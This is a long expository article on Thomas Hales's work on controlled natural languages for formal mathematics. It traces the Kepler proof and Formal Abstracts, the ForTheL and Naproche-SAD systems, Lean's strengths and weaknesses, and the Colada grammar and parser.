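# Thomas Hales's work on controlled natural language for formal mathematics

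## Why Hales wanted a new language: formal proof and the Formal Abstracts project, 2014 to 2018

A controlled natural language is a deliberately restricted part of a natural language such as English, with a grammar and meaning exact enough for a computer to read. Anyone who knows English can follow a text in controlled English, at least intuitively. Thomas Hales, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, argued from 2019 that mathematicians should write formal mathematics in such a language, and he designed one, Colada, with collaborators.

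A very short theorem shows the distance such a language has to cover. In English it reads: the sum of two even integers is even. In Lean, the formal language Hales worked with, one can write it like this:

`theorem even_sum (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n)`

The first bracket introduces two integers, m and n. The next two assume that each is even and name these assumptions hm and hn, so that a proof can refer to them. The conclusion comes after the last colon. None of this is hard, but a mathematician has to learn it, and the English sentence never named the integers. Controlled English would be between ordinary English and Lean, something like "Let m and n be even integers. Then m + n is even", and a program would translate that into the Lean line.

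Such a program needs a grammar, a set of rules for which strings of words are sentences and how their parts fit together. It also needs a parser, which applies those rules to a text and either returns its structure or rejects the text. The program must then translate the structure into a statement in some logic. Two logics matter for Hales's work. First-order logic has predicates ("n is even"), connectives such as "and" and "not", and the phrases "for all" and "there exists", which range over objects but never over predicates or functions. ForTheL, the older controlled English that Hales took as his model, translates into this logic.

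Colada's target was dependent type theory, in which every object has a type, such as "integer". In set theory everything is a set, so one can meaningfully ask whether a Turing machine is a minimal surface, as *Developments in Formal Proofs* (Hales 2014) points out. One cannot write that question down in type theory. "Dependent" means that a type may depend on an object. For example, the type of vectors of length n depends on the number n. Lean and the older system Rocq (formerly Coq) are both based on a version of this theory called the calculus of inductive constructions.

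Lean and Rocq are proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof against stated axioms and rules of logic. People write the definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and a proof that passes the check is called a formal proof.

### The Kepler proof

Hales turned to proof assistants because human referees could not finish checking his proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture is that no packing of equal balls in space is denser than the cannonball pyramid, which fills about 74 percent of the volume. Hales and Sam Ferguson announced the proof in August 1998, with about 300 pages of text and many computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years until they "became exhausted and quit" (Hales 2024, *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*). The full proof was not published until 2006, and then without complete certification.

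In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to check his whole proof of the Kepler conjecture, both text and code, by machine. The team announced that the project was complete on 10 August 2014, and a journal published the official account in 2017. Hales estimates that it took about 20 work years and half a million lines of proof script. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that they corrected hundreds of small errors during the work. Because they formalized a heavily rewritten proof, they do not vouch for every line of the original.

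The rewritten proof existed in two versions, a book in ordinary mathematical prose and a set of scripts for the computer. The team linked them with random seven-letter codes, so that OUIJTWY, for instance, marks the same small trigonometric lemma in both. Hales admits that this duplication broke the programmers' rule "Don't Repeat Yourself" and that keeping the two texts consistent took considerable effort. For any second-generation formal proof of the conjecture, he would want a controlled natural language to generate the formal text from the prose.

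In 2014 Hales saw no technological barrier to formalizing large parts of mathematics. He thought the remaining obstacles were efficiency, cost and ease of use. He also looked forward to software that could extract precise formal statements from ordinary mathematical prose. Proof assistants still have relatively few users. In *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility*, Farmer (2026) makes a back-of-the-envelope guess that fewer than 300,000 people use them, out of more than 30 million mathematicians, engineers, scientists and computing professionals. He attributes this to most proof assistants being complex, using unfamiliar logics, and serving people who want to certify results more than people who want to communicate them. This leaves the question of what formal tools could offer the many mathematicians who will never formalize a proof.

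### Formal Abstracts

Hales's answer was to drop the proofs and keep the statements. In slides from the summer of 2018, Hales, in *Formal Abstracts*, concedes that nobody can reasonably ask for all proofs in formal form with current technology, and proposes a service that should be within reach. It has to meet three requirements:

1. For each published mathematical paper, it states the main theorem or theorems in a language that both people and machines can read.
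2. It links each term in those statements to a precise definition, which people and machines can also read.
3. It grounds every statement and definition in some foundational system for mathematics, so that the chain of definitions ends somewhere.

The slide with this proposal is dated 6 January 2016, and the project's website, Formal Abstracts, gives 2017 as the project's start. In 2018, the Sloan Foundation (2018) granted the University of Pittsburgh $582,852 for the project.

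A formal abstract, or "fabstract", is a formal version of a paper's main results, including its definitions and conjectures. Despite the name, it is not a translation of the paper's own abstract, although the Sloan Foundation's summary of the grant describes roughly that, with graduate students and postdoctoral researchers working through the abstracts of thousands of papers. It omits proofs, but Farmer notes that the scheme allows people to add them later.

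The obvious use for a collection of formal abstracts, or fabstracts, is search, since a machine with access to a theorem's content could find it whatever words the author chose. In *Formal Abstracts*, Floris van Doorn (2018), who was soon to work with Hales in Pittsburgh, lists more uses, including translating mathematics between natural languages and building a "Google Earth for mathematics", a visual map of the whole subject. He also wanted a large data set of formal and informal definitions and theorems for machine-learning projects that would analyse the entire mathematical literature. Machine learning was among Hales's own reasons for the project, and the one use the Sloan Foundation singles out is fabstracts as training material for algorithms that "read" textual mathematics.

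The project rests on Hales's argument that computers can represent mathematics exactly but can only approximate the external world. A database of formal abstracts can therefore hold actual mathematical content in a way that a database of chemical compounds can never hold the compounds. That seems right, but a precise formal statement can still be the wrong one, and there are fewer ways to detect the error in a collection without proofs.

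### Why definitions are the hard part

The number theorist Kevin Buzzard welcomed the news of the grant when it reached the Lean users' online chat in March 2018. In *FABSTRACTS funded*, Buzzard (2018) thought only the learning curve would keep mathematicians from formalizing their own abstracts. A minute later he added that they would also need the definitions they were used to working with.

Writing those definitions is most of the work. Van Doorn says that people who formalize mathematics know well that it is extremely difficult to get a definition right until somebody proves theorems about it. A mistake in a definition tends to show up when an easy lemma can't be proved. One definition in the Kepler project took nearly 40 revisions, even with proofs to expose the mistakes. Freek Wiedijk, on whose advice Hales had chosen his proof assistant for Kepler, had a similar worry about a different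 proposal, to take well-known theorems as axioms. Solovay (2018), in *What is the current state of the research about proving FLT?*, quotes a message in which Wiedijk says that, in his experience, it is very hard to get such statements fully correct without a formal proof of everything.

A project also cannot leave out proofs altogether. Some definitions name something that a theorem has shown to exist. For example, "the algebraic closure of a field" makes sense only once someone has proved that every field has one and that any two are essentially the same. Textbooks often define a concept as "any of the following equivalent" conditions, which assumes a proof that they are equivalent. Van Doorn says bluntly that nobody can build definitions without proving theorems.

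Mathematical vocabulary is also ambiguous, and Hales uses the word "group" as an example. A first-year student learns that a group is a set with an operation, an identity element and inverses, subject to a few axioms. Category theory, the general study of mathematical structures and the maps between them, has a broader notion of "group object" that covers this case along with Lie groups and topological groups. It doesn't cover Poisson-Lie groups, which nearly qualify but have an inverse operation that breaks one of the rules. Quantum groups need another definition, and Hales's open-ended list goes on to 2-groups and n-groups. Readers pick the right sense from context without noticing, but anyone linking each term to a precise definition has to choose correctly every time, in a subject whose standard classification lists over 6,000 subfields.

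A poster by Kenny Lau, included in Hales's slides, shows how much work it can take to formalize one theorem's statement. Lau had formalized in Lean the main parts of the statement of the local Langlands correspondence for tori, a result in number theory. On paper, the statement is one sentence saying that two collections of maps match up in a canonical way. Lau's files came to 3,102 lines, nearly all of which construct the objects mentioned in that sentence.

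The work of writing a formal abstract depends on the concepts in the theorem's statement and hardly at all on the difficulty of its proof. Hales suggested writing formal abstracts for the following week's Fields medallists as an exercise, and went through the favourites. Maryna Viazovska proved that no packing of equal balls in eight dimensions is denser than the E8 packing, a statement close to the Kepler conjecture with the dimension changed. Peter Scholze's work requires perfectoid spaces, and Hales quotes the number theorist Michael Harris, who called them one of the most difficult notions ever introduced in arithmetic geometry. Hales and his colleagues had been free to choose the simplest wording for their own theorem, and they avoided the theory of volume by counting the centres of balls inside a large sphere. A service that covers everyone's papers has to formalize whatever concepts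 those papers use.

Van Doorn's slide of these problems ends with a one-line solution: "Do Formal Abstracts anyway".

### Lean, for and against

Formal Abstracts was to be built on Lean, at least initially. *The Lean Theorem Prover (system description)*, by de Moura, Kong and colleagues, describes Lean as a project of Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University with a small trusted kernel, the core that does the final checking. Hales published a review of Lean on 18 September 2018, with eleven complaints, and covered the same ground in *Mathematical Definitions, Formally Speaking* (2019). He liked the syntax. For example, one writes x+y to add two elements of a group, and Lean works out which group is meant. He also liked that Mario Carneiro had spelled out exactly what Lean's logic means and built a model of it in set theory, and that users can write extensions to Lean in Lean itself.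 Hales lived in Pittsburgh, the centre of work on Lean's library, and went to the group's meetings.

Hales had serious complaints about Lean. It was very hard to learn to use well, and he thought it might not suit anyone who wasn't writing a thesis on it or being guided by Buzzard. It was also unstable. Lean 3 had broken the libraries written for Lean 2, and Lean 4 was sure to break those written for Lean 3. Lean had separate libraries of results for groups written with a multiplication sign and groups written with a plus sign, which Hales expected mathematicians to find absurd. He also disliked that users had to decide whether each piece of data belonged inside a structure or outside it as a parameter, because the choice had no mathematical meaning. Lean also had trouble with "diamonds", where a structure inherits the same thing by two different routes.

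Lean's users took Hales's review fairly well. Buzzard (2018) opened a discussion, *Hales' review of Lean*, the same day. He was not too bothered about the learning curve, which he expected better documentation to fix, though he had spent a year learning Lean and still wasn't very good at it. Carneiro thought Hales was wrong about instability. He said people had "morally" ported the old libraries, and had rebuilt them for reasons of management and design. Buzzard asked whether existing tricks already dealt with most of the duplication between plus and times.

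They mostly accepted the criticisms about structures. Patrick Massot called the last three complaints real problems that he had no idea how to fix. Reid Barton said the issue of inside and outside had caused him more trouble than anything else on the list, but he knew of no prover that handled it better, and he wondered how much of the review was due to the difficulty of formal methods. Edward Ayers agreed, saying that people switch between views of a structure without effort, while computers need every switch spelled out.

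That defence is fair to Lean but doesn't help Formal Abstracts. If every proof assistant makes structures awkward, a mathematician who only wants to state a theorem will face that awkwardness whichever system is underneath. Hales was also right about stability. Lean 4, which arrived in 2021, is not backwards-compatible with Lean 3, according to EPFL's online entry on Lean. But this did not permanently drive mathematicians away. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as changing how they work, because they can build on a formalized result wherever it appeared.

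Very little of Formal Abstracts existed in the summer of 2018. On 24 August, some weeks before the review, van Doorn told an audience that the project was "as of now vaporware", and that he had not yet worked on it himself and did not know all the plans in detail. The first step would be to devise a formal language that software could parse into various proof assistants, starting with Lean. A small team would then build a library of definitions, and after that the project would offer a service where mathematicians could search and contribute. Contributors would need no special training in dependent type theory, because they would use a web page and a support team in Hanoi would turn their submissions into polished formal scripts. Van Doorn expected the audience to ask how the project would set up algebraic structures and what it would do when papers define the same concept in slightly different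 ways, and he closed by answering "We don't know yet!"

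## The 2019 argument for controlled English, and its model, ForTheL

The first step for Formal Abstracts was to devise a language. On 27 May 2019, nine months after van Doorn's "vaporware" talk, Hales presented a plan for a controlled natural language for Lean at the end of a talk on mathematical definitions at the Big Proof workshop in Edinburgh. A blog post, "An argument for controlled natural languages in mathematics", followed on 20 June. When Teixeira (2021), in *Controlled Natural Language*, asked Lean's users whether anyone had worked on such a language, one of the first replies linked to that post.

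### Hales's case

The argument rests partly on the size of the mathematical vocabulary. For comparison, the Oxford English Dictionary has 273,000 headwords, and medicine has about 250,000 technical terms. Hales gave no total for mathematics, but he showed how freely mathematicians invent words. The Victorian algebraist J. J. Sylvester used "allotrious", "kenotheme" and "rhizoristic" in a single paper. The proof of the Kepler conjecture uses "quoin", "crown" and "anchor" as technical terms. Category theorists call a certain kind of subcategory "lluf", which is "full" spelled backwards. A controlled language for all of mathematics can't come with a complete dictionary, so it must let authors add words as they write.

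Ordinary mathematical writing is also too imprecise for computers in places where human readers have no difficulty. Mathematicians say that the integers lie inside the rational numbers, but the usual constructions make an integer and the corresponding rational number different objects. Mizar, an old and influential proof assistant, removes the copy of the smaller system from the larger one and puts the original in its place, which Hales called "an act of butchery". He also thought it arbitrary, since one could do the same with the rationals inside the p-adic numbers, which also extend them.

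HOL Light, one of the two proof assistants used in the Kepler proof, treats natural numbers and real numbers as separate types and requires explicit conversion between them. Its statement of the Kepler conjecture contains the expression `&(CARD(V INTER ball(vec 0,r)))`, which is the number of ball centres in a ball of radius r. The ampersand only converts that number from a natural number to a real one. A mathematician reading the formal statement has to skip over details like this.

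Hales wanted mathematicians to read controlled English instead. He took his definition of a controlled natural language from Kuhn's *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (2015), and meant it to exclude Esperanto and programming languages. The boundary is less clear than these exclusions suggest, and Kuhn calls the label "a very fuzzy term".

The last premise is that a controlled language for mathematics is feasible. Hales could point to working systems that other people had already built. The ones he described translated their input into first-order logic or, in one case, into a graph of linked concepts, but none produced Lean.

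These premises make a good case for a language that people can read and extend, but they don't establish that mathematicians avoid Lean because of its notation. Some of the looseness Hales listed would also remain in a different notation. For example, if a text says in English that the integers lie inside the rationals, somebody still has to choose between surgery and conversion when a program turns the text into formal code.

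### From Kiev to Bonn

Hales traced the idea of a controlled natural language for mathematics to the "mathematical vernacular" that the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn described in 1987, and to Mizar, which Andrzej Trybulec started in the 1970s. In *A Survey of Languages for Formalizing Mathematics* (2020), however, Kaliszyk and Rabe say that Mizar only looks like a controlled natural language. De Lon's *Natural Language Understanding In Natural Proof Checking* compares Mizar with ForTheL using a line of group theory. The Mizar version contains `ex a' being Element of G st a * a' = 1.G`. In ForTheL, the same claim is "there exists an element a' of G such that a * a' = 1".

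ForTheL, short for "Formal Theory Language", grew out of research in Soviet Kiev. Lyaletski and Verchinine (2010), who took part in that research, recount its history in *Evidence Algorithm and System for Automated Deduction*. In the early 1960s Victor Glushkov, who ran the city's institute of cybernetics, wanted a computer to help him verify long, routine algebra. His group saw early on that nobody would want to write mathematics in plain first-order logic.

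They got around this with a small grammatical trick that ForTheL still uses. A basic statement in first-order logic is a relation symbol followed by its arguments, such as Subgroup(H, G), while an English sentence has a subject and a predicate. They made the first argument the subject and turned the rest into a noun phrase, giving "H is a subgroup of G."

The group built a language based on Russian on this principle, with nouns, adjectives and special quantifiers, and ran the first experiments with a complete text checker in 1976 and 1977. Every sentence had an underlying logical formula, so one member, A. Zhezherun, could write a program that translated mathematical statements between Russian and English by changing only the surface wording. Lyaletski and Verchinine recall that the program worked surprisingly well. Glushkov named the checker the System for Automated Deduction, or SAD, in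 1980.

Andrei Paskevich later completed an English version of SAD in his doctoral work, defended in 2007. *Integration of controlled natural language in formal mathematics systems* (Cerna, De Lon and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first proof assistant that made it practical to formalize mathematics directly in controlled natural language.

Meanwhile, Peter Koepke's group in Bonn had started Naproche, a project that brought in linguists. Cramer, whose 2013 thesis completed the first Naproche system, worked on problems such as functions that a text introduces implicitly. A proof may contain the statement "for every x there is an f(x) such that ...", after which its author treats f as a function. Humayoun and Raffalli's MathNat, a similarly ambitious system from the University of Savoie, handles pronouns, different wordings of the same sentence, and the difference between "x and y are positive",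 which is about each number, and "x and y are equal", which is about the pair.

ForTheL uses much less linguistics than either, but the Bonn group eventually adopted it. Cerna and colleagues explain that the first Naproche was weaker than SAD at finding proofs automatically, which made it hard to formalize anything. SAD's advantage was in its provers, so the switch doesn't count against linguistics as such. Steffen Frerix worked on the SAD code in Bonn in 2018, and Hales studied the combined system, Naproche-SAD.

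### One definition, from sentence to formula

Eleven days after Hales's talk, Koepke (2019), in *A ForTheL-like CNL for Lean*, rewrote Hales's sample text in ForTheL. The note is two pages long and gets as far as the Sylow theorems, which concern subgroups whose size is the largest possible power of a prime. It has to build up its vocabulary first, and it does so in lines like these:

- "[synonym number/-s]" makes "number" and "numbers" the same word.
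- "A number is a notion" adds the noun "number". "Notion" is ForTheL's term for a kind of thing.
- "Let m, n, p, q denote numbers" reserves four letters.
- "m ∗ n is a number" allows a multiplication sign between two numbers.

The second and fourth lines are signatures, which introduce a word or symbol without defining it. Each adds a rule to the grammar and a symbol to the logic.

The definition of "divisor" can then use all of this. It opens with "A divisor of n is a number m such that" and closes with the condition "n = m ∗ a for some number a". Schütz (2022), in *ForTheL's FTL dialect*, gives a full grammar of the plain-text version of ForTheL, based largely on Paskevich's. By its rules the sentence comes apart like this, with some intermediate layers left out:

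```
notion definition
   notion head:          A divisor of n
   verb:                 is
   article:              a
   class noun
      basic noun:        number m
      right attribute:   such that + statement
         formula:        n = m * a
         late quantifier: for some number a
```

A late quantifier follows the formula it governs. Mathematicians often write quantifiers this way, and the translation moves them to the front.

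To turn the tree into logic, the parser replaces every noun with a condition on a variable. Koepke had explained this at Big Proof, the day after Hales spoke. In *Modeling Human Proof Checking in the Naproche-SAD System* (Koepke 2019) he calls the conditions type guards: "the real number x" becomes realNumber(x). Under the same rule, the definition of "divisor" becomes

∀n ( number(n) → ∀m ( divisor(m, n) ↔ number(m) ∧ ∃a ( number(a) ∧ n = m ∗ a ) ) )

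This means that if n is a number, then m is a divisor of n exactly when m is a number and some number a satisfies n = m ∗ a. The condition that n is a number comes from the line that reserved the letter. The formula uses the Kiev trick in divisor(m, n), where m, the subject of the English sentence, is again the first argument.

The definition also adds a noun to the grammar, "divisor of" followed by a term. Koepke's next sentence adds a verb by letting "m divides n" stand for "m is a divisor of n". After these two sentences, the parser accepts "Every divisor of p divides q", which it would have rejected before, and reads it as ∀m ( divisor(m, p) → divisor(m, q) ).

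None of this guarantees that a definition is right. Koepke's note defines the conjugate of a subgroup H by an element g as the subgroup K such that x is in K exactly when gxg⁻¹ is in K. The last K should be an H. As written, the condition never mentions H, and both the whole group and its one-element subgroup satisfy it. The definition of "subgroup" requires only that every element of H be an element of G, not that the two groups multiply in the same way.

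The note is a quick sketch that states the Sylow theorems as axioms, so no proof could expose these mistakes. Van Doorn worries about this risk in definitions without proofs, and good grammar doesn't remove it. But any algebraist can find both mistakes by reading the page, which would be harder in a language they had never learned.

### How the checking works

When a text contains proofs, Naproche-SAD goes through them sentence by sentence. Koepke's main example is a theorem from Walter Rudin's analysis textbook: if x and y are real numbers and x is positive, then n · x > y for some positive integer n.

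Before trying to prove a statement, the system checks that it makes sense. The text has introduced multiplication only for real numbers, and n is a positive integer. An earlier line, "A positive integer is a real number", gives the formula posInt(x) → realNumber(x), so the system can prove that n is real and accept the product. Similarly, the text introduces x/y only for nonzero y, so the system accepts a fraction only where it can prove from the preceding text that the denominator isn't zero. Type checkers for programming languages don't usually do this, but a careful reader does much the same.

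The system then splits each statement into small proof tasks. To prove "A and B", it proves A, then proves B using A, so the order of the two halves can matter. It settles trivial tasks itself and sends the others to E Prover, Stephan Schulz's automatic prover for first-order logic. If E Prover fails, the system can unfold some definitions and send the task again. *Interaction with Formal Mathematical Documents in Isabelle/PIDE* (2019) reports that one task can take several seconds.

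The author can therefore skip only the steps that E Prover can fill in. Where Rudin derives one inequality from another without comment, Koepke has to write out a chain of equalities and cite an earlier result by number. Otherwise the two proofs closely parallel each other, and a student who could follow Rudin's could also follow the ForTheL text.

*GFLean* (Pathak, 2024) reports that the method has been used to formalize group theory up to the Sylow theorems, early chapters of Rudin, and set theory up to Silver's theorem on the arithmetic of infinite cardinals.

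### What Hales learned from Naproche-SAD

Hales's first lesson was that such a system can be small. Naproche-SAD had about 8,000 lines of Haskell, a programming language well suited to parsers. It uses parser combinators, which let the programmer write many tiny parsers, each for one sort of phrase, and join them into larger ones.

He also noted that the grammar is "not quite" context-free. In a context-free grammar, each rule defines what a category such as "noun" can consist of, regardless of the surrounding words, and the rules are fixed in advance. ForTheL has a fixed list of categories, but a text can add rules to the categories called primitive, as the definition of "divisor" did. This addresses the vocabulary problem, since an author who needs "lluf" or "quoin" can declare it.

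It takes surprisingly little linguistics to produce passable English. Hales attributed this to stock phrases, synonyms and filler words. In the grammar that Schütz gives, "then", "hence", "thus", "therefore" and "consequently" are interchangeable, and so are "assume", "presume" and "suppose". An author can put "we have" in front of a formula without changing its meaning. The grammar doesn't check agreement. It treats "is", "are" and "be" as one word, and "a" and "an" as another, so it would accept "A divisor of n are an number m", and writing correct English is up to the author.

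The figure of 8,000 lines is a poor guide to how much work a language for Lean would take. ForTheL includes one number system in another by declaring that "A positive integer is a rational number". This works because a notion is only a predicate, and one object can satisfy several predicates. Koepke says that notions don't fit any of the standard type theories. Kaliszyk and Rabe consider loose types of this sort the friendliest to people and the hardest to automate, and they put Lean among the stricter systems, where each object has a single type. Hales wanted ForTheL's English on top of Lean's types, but that English is easy partly because ForTheL doesn't have such types.

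### Is controlled English worth the trouble?

People often complain that controlled English is easy to read but hard to write. Because it looks like ordinary English, writers are more likely than they would be in Lean to forget that the grammar allows only certain phrases. For example, ForTheL has a rule for "it is wrong that" but none for "it is false that", and a sentence that begins with "if" must include "then".

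*GFLean* translates a simplified version of ForTheL into Lean. Cerna and colleagues report that it handled 42 of 62 statements from an undergraduate textbook, after minor rewording. Most of the other 20 failed because the language didn't cover their phrasing. Patrick Massot built Verbose Lean, a small controlled language, for teaching. Its sentences are close to what students should write on paper, but slightly harder to type than ordinary Lean.

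This objection is much less serious for Formal Abstracts than it would be for a project that needs thousands of mathematicians to write long proofs. One person writes a formal abstract and many people may read it, and Formal Abstracts already planned to have a support team polish the submissions.

Controlled English still uses formulas, which weakens another objection, that people who are comfortable with formulas gain nothing from seeing them in English. Koepke's definition of "divisor" contains an ordinary equation, surrounded by the words a textbook would use. Mathematicians are as comfortable with formulas as anyone, and they write their papers mostly in sentences. They tend to dislike reading and writing code, as Kaliszyk and Rabe note, acknowledging Wiedijk. The objection does hold for people who have already learned Lean, because controlled English would give them a second syntax for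 things they can already say.

Kevin Buzzard was one of those people, but he still wanted controlled English for his students. His abstract for a workshop that Hales and Koepke held in Bonn in February 2020 appears in the Hausdorff Center for Mathematics' *Mathematical Language and Practical Type Theory* (2020). He had spent a term at Imperial College trying to persuade undergraduates in algebraic geometry that formalizing their course was worthwhile, possible and fun. He admitted that it was "sometimes none of those things", and expected that introducing a controlled natural language as soon as possible would solve some of the problems he met. His experience is good evidence that the difficulty was real, but his view that such a language would help is only an experienced teacher's forecast, since his students had none to try.

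At the same workshop, Verchinine, one of the Kiev veterans, asked whether the natural features of a language like ForTheL are merely "syntactical sugar", a nicer spelling of the same formulas. Paskevich had hoped that the extra information in natural phrasing would also help the machine find proofs. Older work gives this hope some support. In "every subgroup of G", the noun limits what the quantifier ranges over. Lyaletski and Verchinine report that their colleague M. Morokhovets found several classes of statements where a prover could ignore such limits during the search and check them at the end. The result is modest, and Hales's case doesn't depend on it, because formal abstracts don't require finding proofs.

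The lack of a library is a bigger problem for Hales. By 2020, the largest proof assistants had collections of around 100,000 theorems. Kaliszyk and Rabe found no controlled natural language with a substantial collection, and called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Five years later, Cerna and colleagues still knew of no controlled language that had scaled to a library like Lean's, and thought it unclear how anyone would keep one readable and consistent at that size.

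## Colada: the grammar, the parser and how far they got, 2019 to 2021

ForTheL gave Hales a model for the English half of his language but none for the types, so he and his collaborators in the Formal Abstracts project designed their own language, Colada. *A Mathematical Language* (Hales, 2021) summarizes the design for a talk at Harvard on 24 February 2021. Colada borrows from Lean, earlier controlled languages and TeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use to write papers. Its statements get their meaning from dependent type theory.

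Hales did not list what he took from TeX, but the Bonn group's experience with plain text shows how TeX can help. TeX authors put formulas between dollar signs, so a parser can distinguish the variable a from the article "a". The older ForTheL parser read text without these markers, so it could take the "a" in "the closure of X as a metric space" for a variable. If a text had defined both vectors and vector spaces, the parser could also read "vector space" as a vector named "space".

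### What a translation into Lean requires

In ForTheL, "Let n be an even integer" gives two conditions of the same kind, integer(n) and even(n). In Lean, "integer" is the type of n, and "even" is a separate assumption about n. A translator has to know whether each word gives a type or an assumption, and some phrases can be read both ways. "Positive integer" can be a type in its own right, or it can mean an integer plus an assumption that it is positive. A theorem stated for one form doesn't apply directly to the other.

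Formulas leave out even more than sentences do. Suppose a text says: "Let G be an abelian group, and let x and y be elements of G. Then x + y = y + x." The equation never mentions G. In first-order logic, plus(x, y) has two arguments, so either the whole text has only one addition or the author must write the group as a third argument. In Lean 3, the version of Lean at the time, `x + y` was short for this:

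`@has_add.add G i x y`

The sign at the front makes Lean show arguments that it normally hides. Of the four arguments here, G is the type of x and y, and i is the data that defines addition on G. Users almost never write G and i, which are called implicit arguments. Lean infers G from the types of x and y, then searches for i through a chain of facts, such as that every abelian group is a group and every group written with a plus sign has an addition. Hales compared this search to the logic programming language Prolog.

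Colada could leave that search to Lean, which makes Lean a more convenient target than it first looks. A translator would only have to print `x + y`, provided it had already declared x, y and G correctly. The declarations are harder. In the usual Lean style, "an abelian group G" becomes a type G and a group structure on it. A subgroup H of G is not a type, so "x is in H" becomes a statement about x, while "x is in G" gives x its type. The two English phrases look the same, so the translator has to keep track of what kind of thing each letter stands for.

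Number systems cause similar trouble. Readers of English would not expect the order of terms in an equation to matter. But if q is a rational number and n a natural number, Lean in 2020 accepted `q = n`, converting n automatically, and rejected `n = q`.

Hales knew Lean's own syntax well. In *syntax* (Barton 2018), a thread on the Lean users' online chat, Mario Carneiro recalled in May 2019 that Hales had written a grammar of Lean for Menhir, a tool that generates parsers from grammars. Carneiro thought it was probably the closest approximation anyone had. An exact grammar wasn't possible because Lean isn't context-free and its users can add notation in the middle of a file. This is a bigger obstacle to reading Lean than to writing it, because a translator that produces Lean can use only the few forms it needs.

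### Han's parser

Jesse Michael Han belonged to Hales's group in Pittsburgh and had worked with van Doorn on a formal proof that the usual axioms of set theory do not settle the continuum hypothesis. He wrote a parser for Colada in Haskell, the language of Naproche-SAD. Han, in *colada-parser*, calls it "still experimental and under heavy development". It works from small pieces up to whole documents:

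1. The lowest level recognizes tokens, the smallest units of a text. These include words, literal values, punctuation marks and brackets.
2. Parser combinators handle phrases. If one parser accepts "let" and another accepts a variable, a combinator can build a third that accepts the first followed by the second. Other combinators make a piece optional or allow a choice between two pieces.
3. The parser carries a state along as it reads. A language that grows needs some such memory, because a phrase that the author introduces on page one has to be recognizable on page two.
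4. The basic unit of a document is a text item. The parser has to read the complete document as a "program text", which is a list of text items.
5. If this succeeds, the program writes the parse tree to a new file. For an input file called `my_file`, the tree goes into `my_file.parsed`.

Han also built a small markup language for adding phrases to the grammar. A question mark after a word makes it optional, and a vertical bar inside brackets separates alternatives. Here is an invented pattern, which does not come from Colada's own phrase lists:

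`we? (say | write) that?`

The pattern allows an optional "we", then either "say" or "write", then an optional "that". This makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 accepted strings, from "say" to "we write that". The program reads the pattern as data, then generates a parser from it for use later in the text. Given "we write that", the new parser takes the optional "we", tries "say" without success, matches "write" and takes the optional "that". It would reject "that we write" because the order is fixed.

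This is a convenient way to produce the stock phrases and filler words that Hales had admired in Naproche-SAD. One line of markup covers eight wordings, so a sentence with three such lines has 512 versions. The variety is shallow, though, because someone has to list every alternative in advance.

Turning a parse tree into a Lean statement takes several more steps. The tree for "x + y = y + x" records an equation between two sums, and it can be the same whether x and y are integers, matrices or elements of G. A second program has to match each word with a Lean definition, work out the declarations and print Lean code. Lean then has to fill in the implicit arguments and check that the types agree. A text in controlled English acquires only after these steps the meaning in dependent type theory that Hales intended. Han's instructions end with the parse tree and describe no program for the later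 steps.

### The Stacks Project as a test

By January 2020 the parser was far enough along for people to suggest texts to try it on. Johan Commelin, a mathematician and Lean user, watched a talk by Hales on controlled language and Formal Abstracts, then asked in *CNL and the Stack Project* (Commelin 2020) whether someone could preprocess the Stacks Project so that the parser could read it. The Stacks Project is a huge, free, collaborative online reference work on algebraic geometry. Commelin thought it was a good target because its contributors write in a very strict subset of LaTeX and in a fairly formal style. Alex Best added that the Stacks Project marks the term being defined in each definition.

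Han thought the experiment would be interesting, and definitely easier than one on all the mathematics pages of Wikipedia. But the parser accepted only "certain canned phrases in a certain order", so other software would first have to match the book's sentences with their equivalents in controlled English, which is most of the problem. Colada was a language for people to write in, and Han's answer shows that its parser could not read even unusually disciplined prose written outside the language.

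Commelin had already found a much smaller task on the same book difficult. He and Josef Urban, a specialist in machine learning for theorem proving, had tried to link each technical term in the Stacks Project to its definition, using a simple statistical match on nearby words. If a text introduced X as a scheme and called it "normal" much later, their program missed the connection unless the word "scheme" occurred within about ten words of "normal". If "group" was nearby, the program was likely to link "normal" to normal subgroups instead. Commelin remembered the results as "cute, but not impressive". A type-based translator would have an advantage, since it would keep a record that X was a scheme, however much earlier X had been introduced.

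Nobody in the discussion offered to carry out the plan.

### Bonn, February 2020

Two weeks later Hales and Koepke held a four-day workshop in Bonn for 34 people, including linguists, Lean developers and veterans of the Kiev project. According to the University of Bonn's workshop page (2020), the Naproche group and Formal Abstracts had begun to develop a controlled natural language for Lean.

The workshop schedule from the Hausdorff Center for Mathematics allots plenty of time to systems that Colada could draw on, with a laboratory session on formalizing with Naproche-SAD, a talk on how that system parses ForTheL, and a tutorial on Grammatical Framework, Aarne Ranta's toolkit for writing grammars of natural languages. It lists no talk on Colada itself and no demonstration of it, though the laboratory and discussion sessions may well have covered the language. Hales spoke the day before the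 workshop, at Koepke's retirement colloquium, on the formalization of mathematics in general.

Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean 4's developers, presented a different approach. Lean 4 was to have a front end that users could extend in Lean itself, far enough to embed a complete special-purpose language. In his abstract for the Hausdorff Center for Mathematics, Ullrich calls his experiments with this a first attempt. By July, the Lean 4 code included a demonstration that read a ForTheL-like language directly. This approach needs no separate translator program, because the controlled English becomes another notation within Lean, but it does not settle what a phrase such as "positive integer" should mean.

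The Bonn group also built a translator from ForTheL to Lean. In the older Naproche-SAD, parsing and translation into first-order logic shared some of their code. Adrian De Lon, Koepke and Anton Lorenzen separated them, so that the parser now produced a tree that was not tied to any particular logic. One program could turn this tree into first-order formulas, and another could turn it into Lean. The Lean program turned each ForTheL definition into a Lean definition and each theorem into a Lean theorem, with the theorem's assumptions as arguments and its claim after the last colon. Later statements referred to earlier definitions by name instead of repeating their contents. For basic notions, the program had ready-made links to Lean's libraries.

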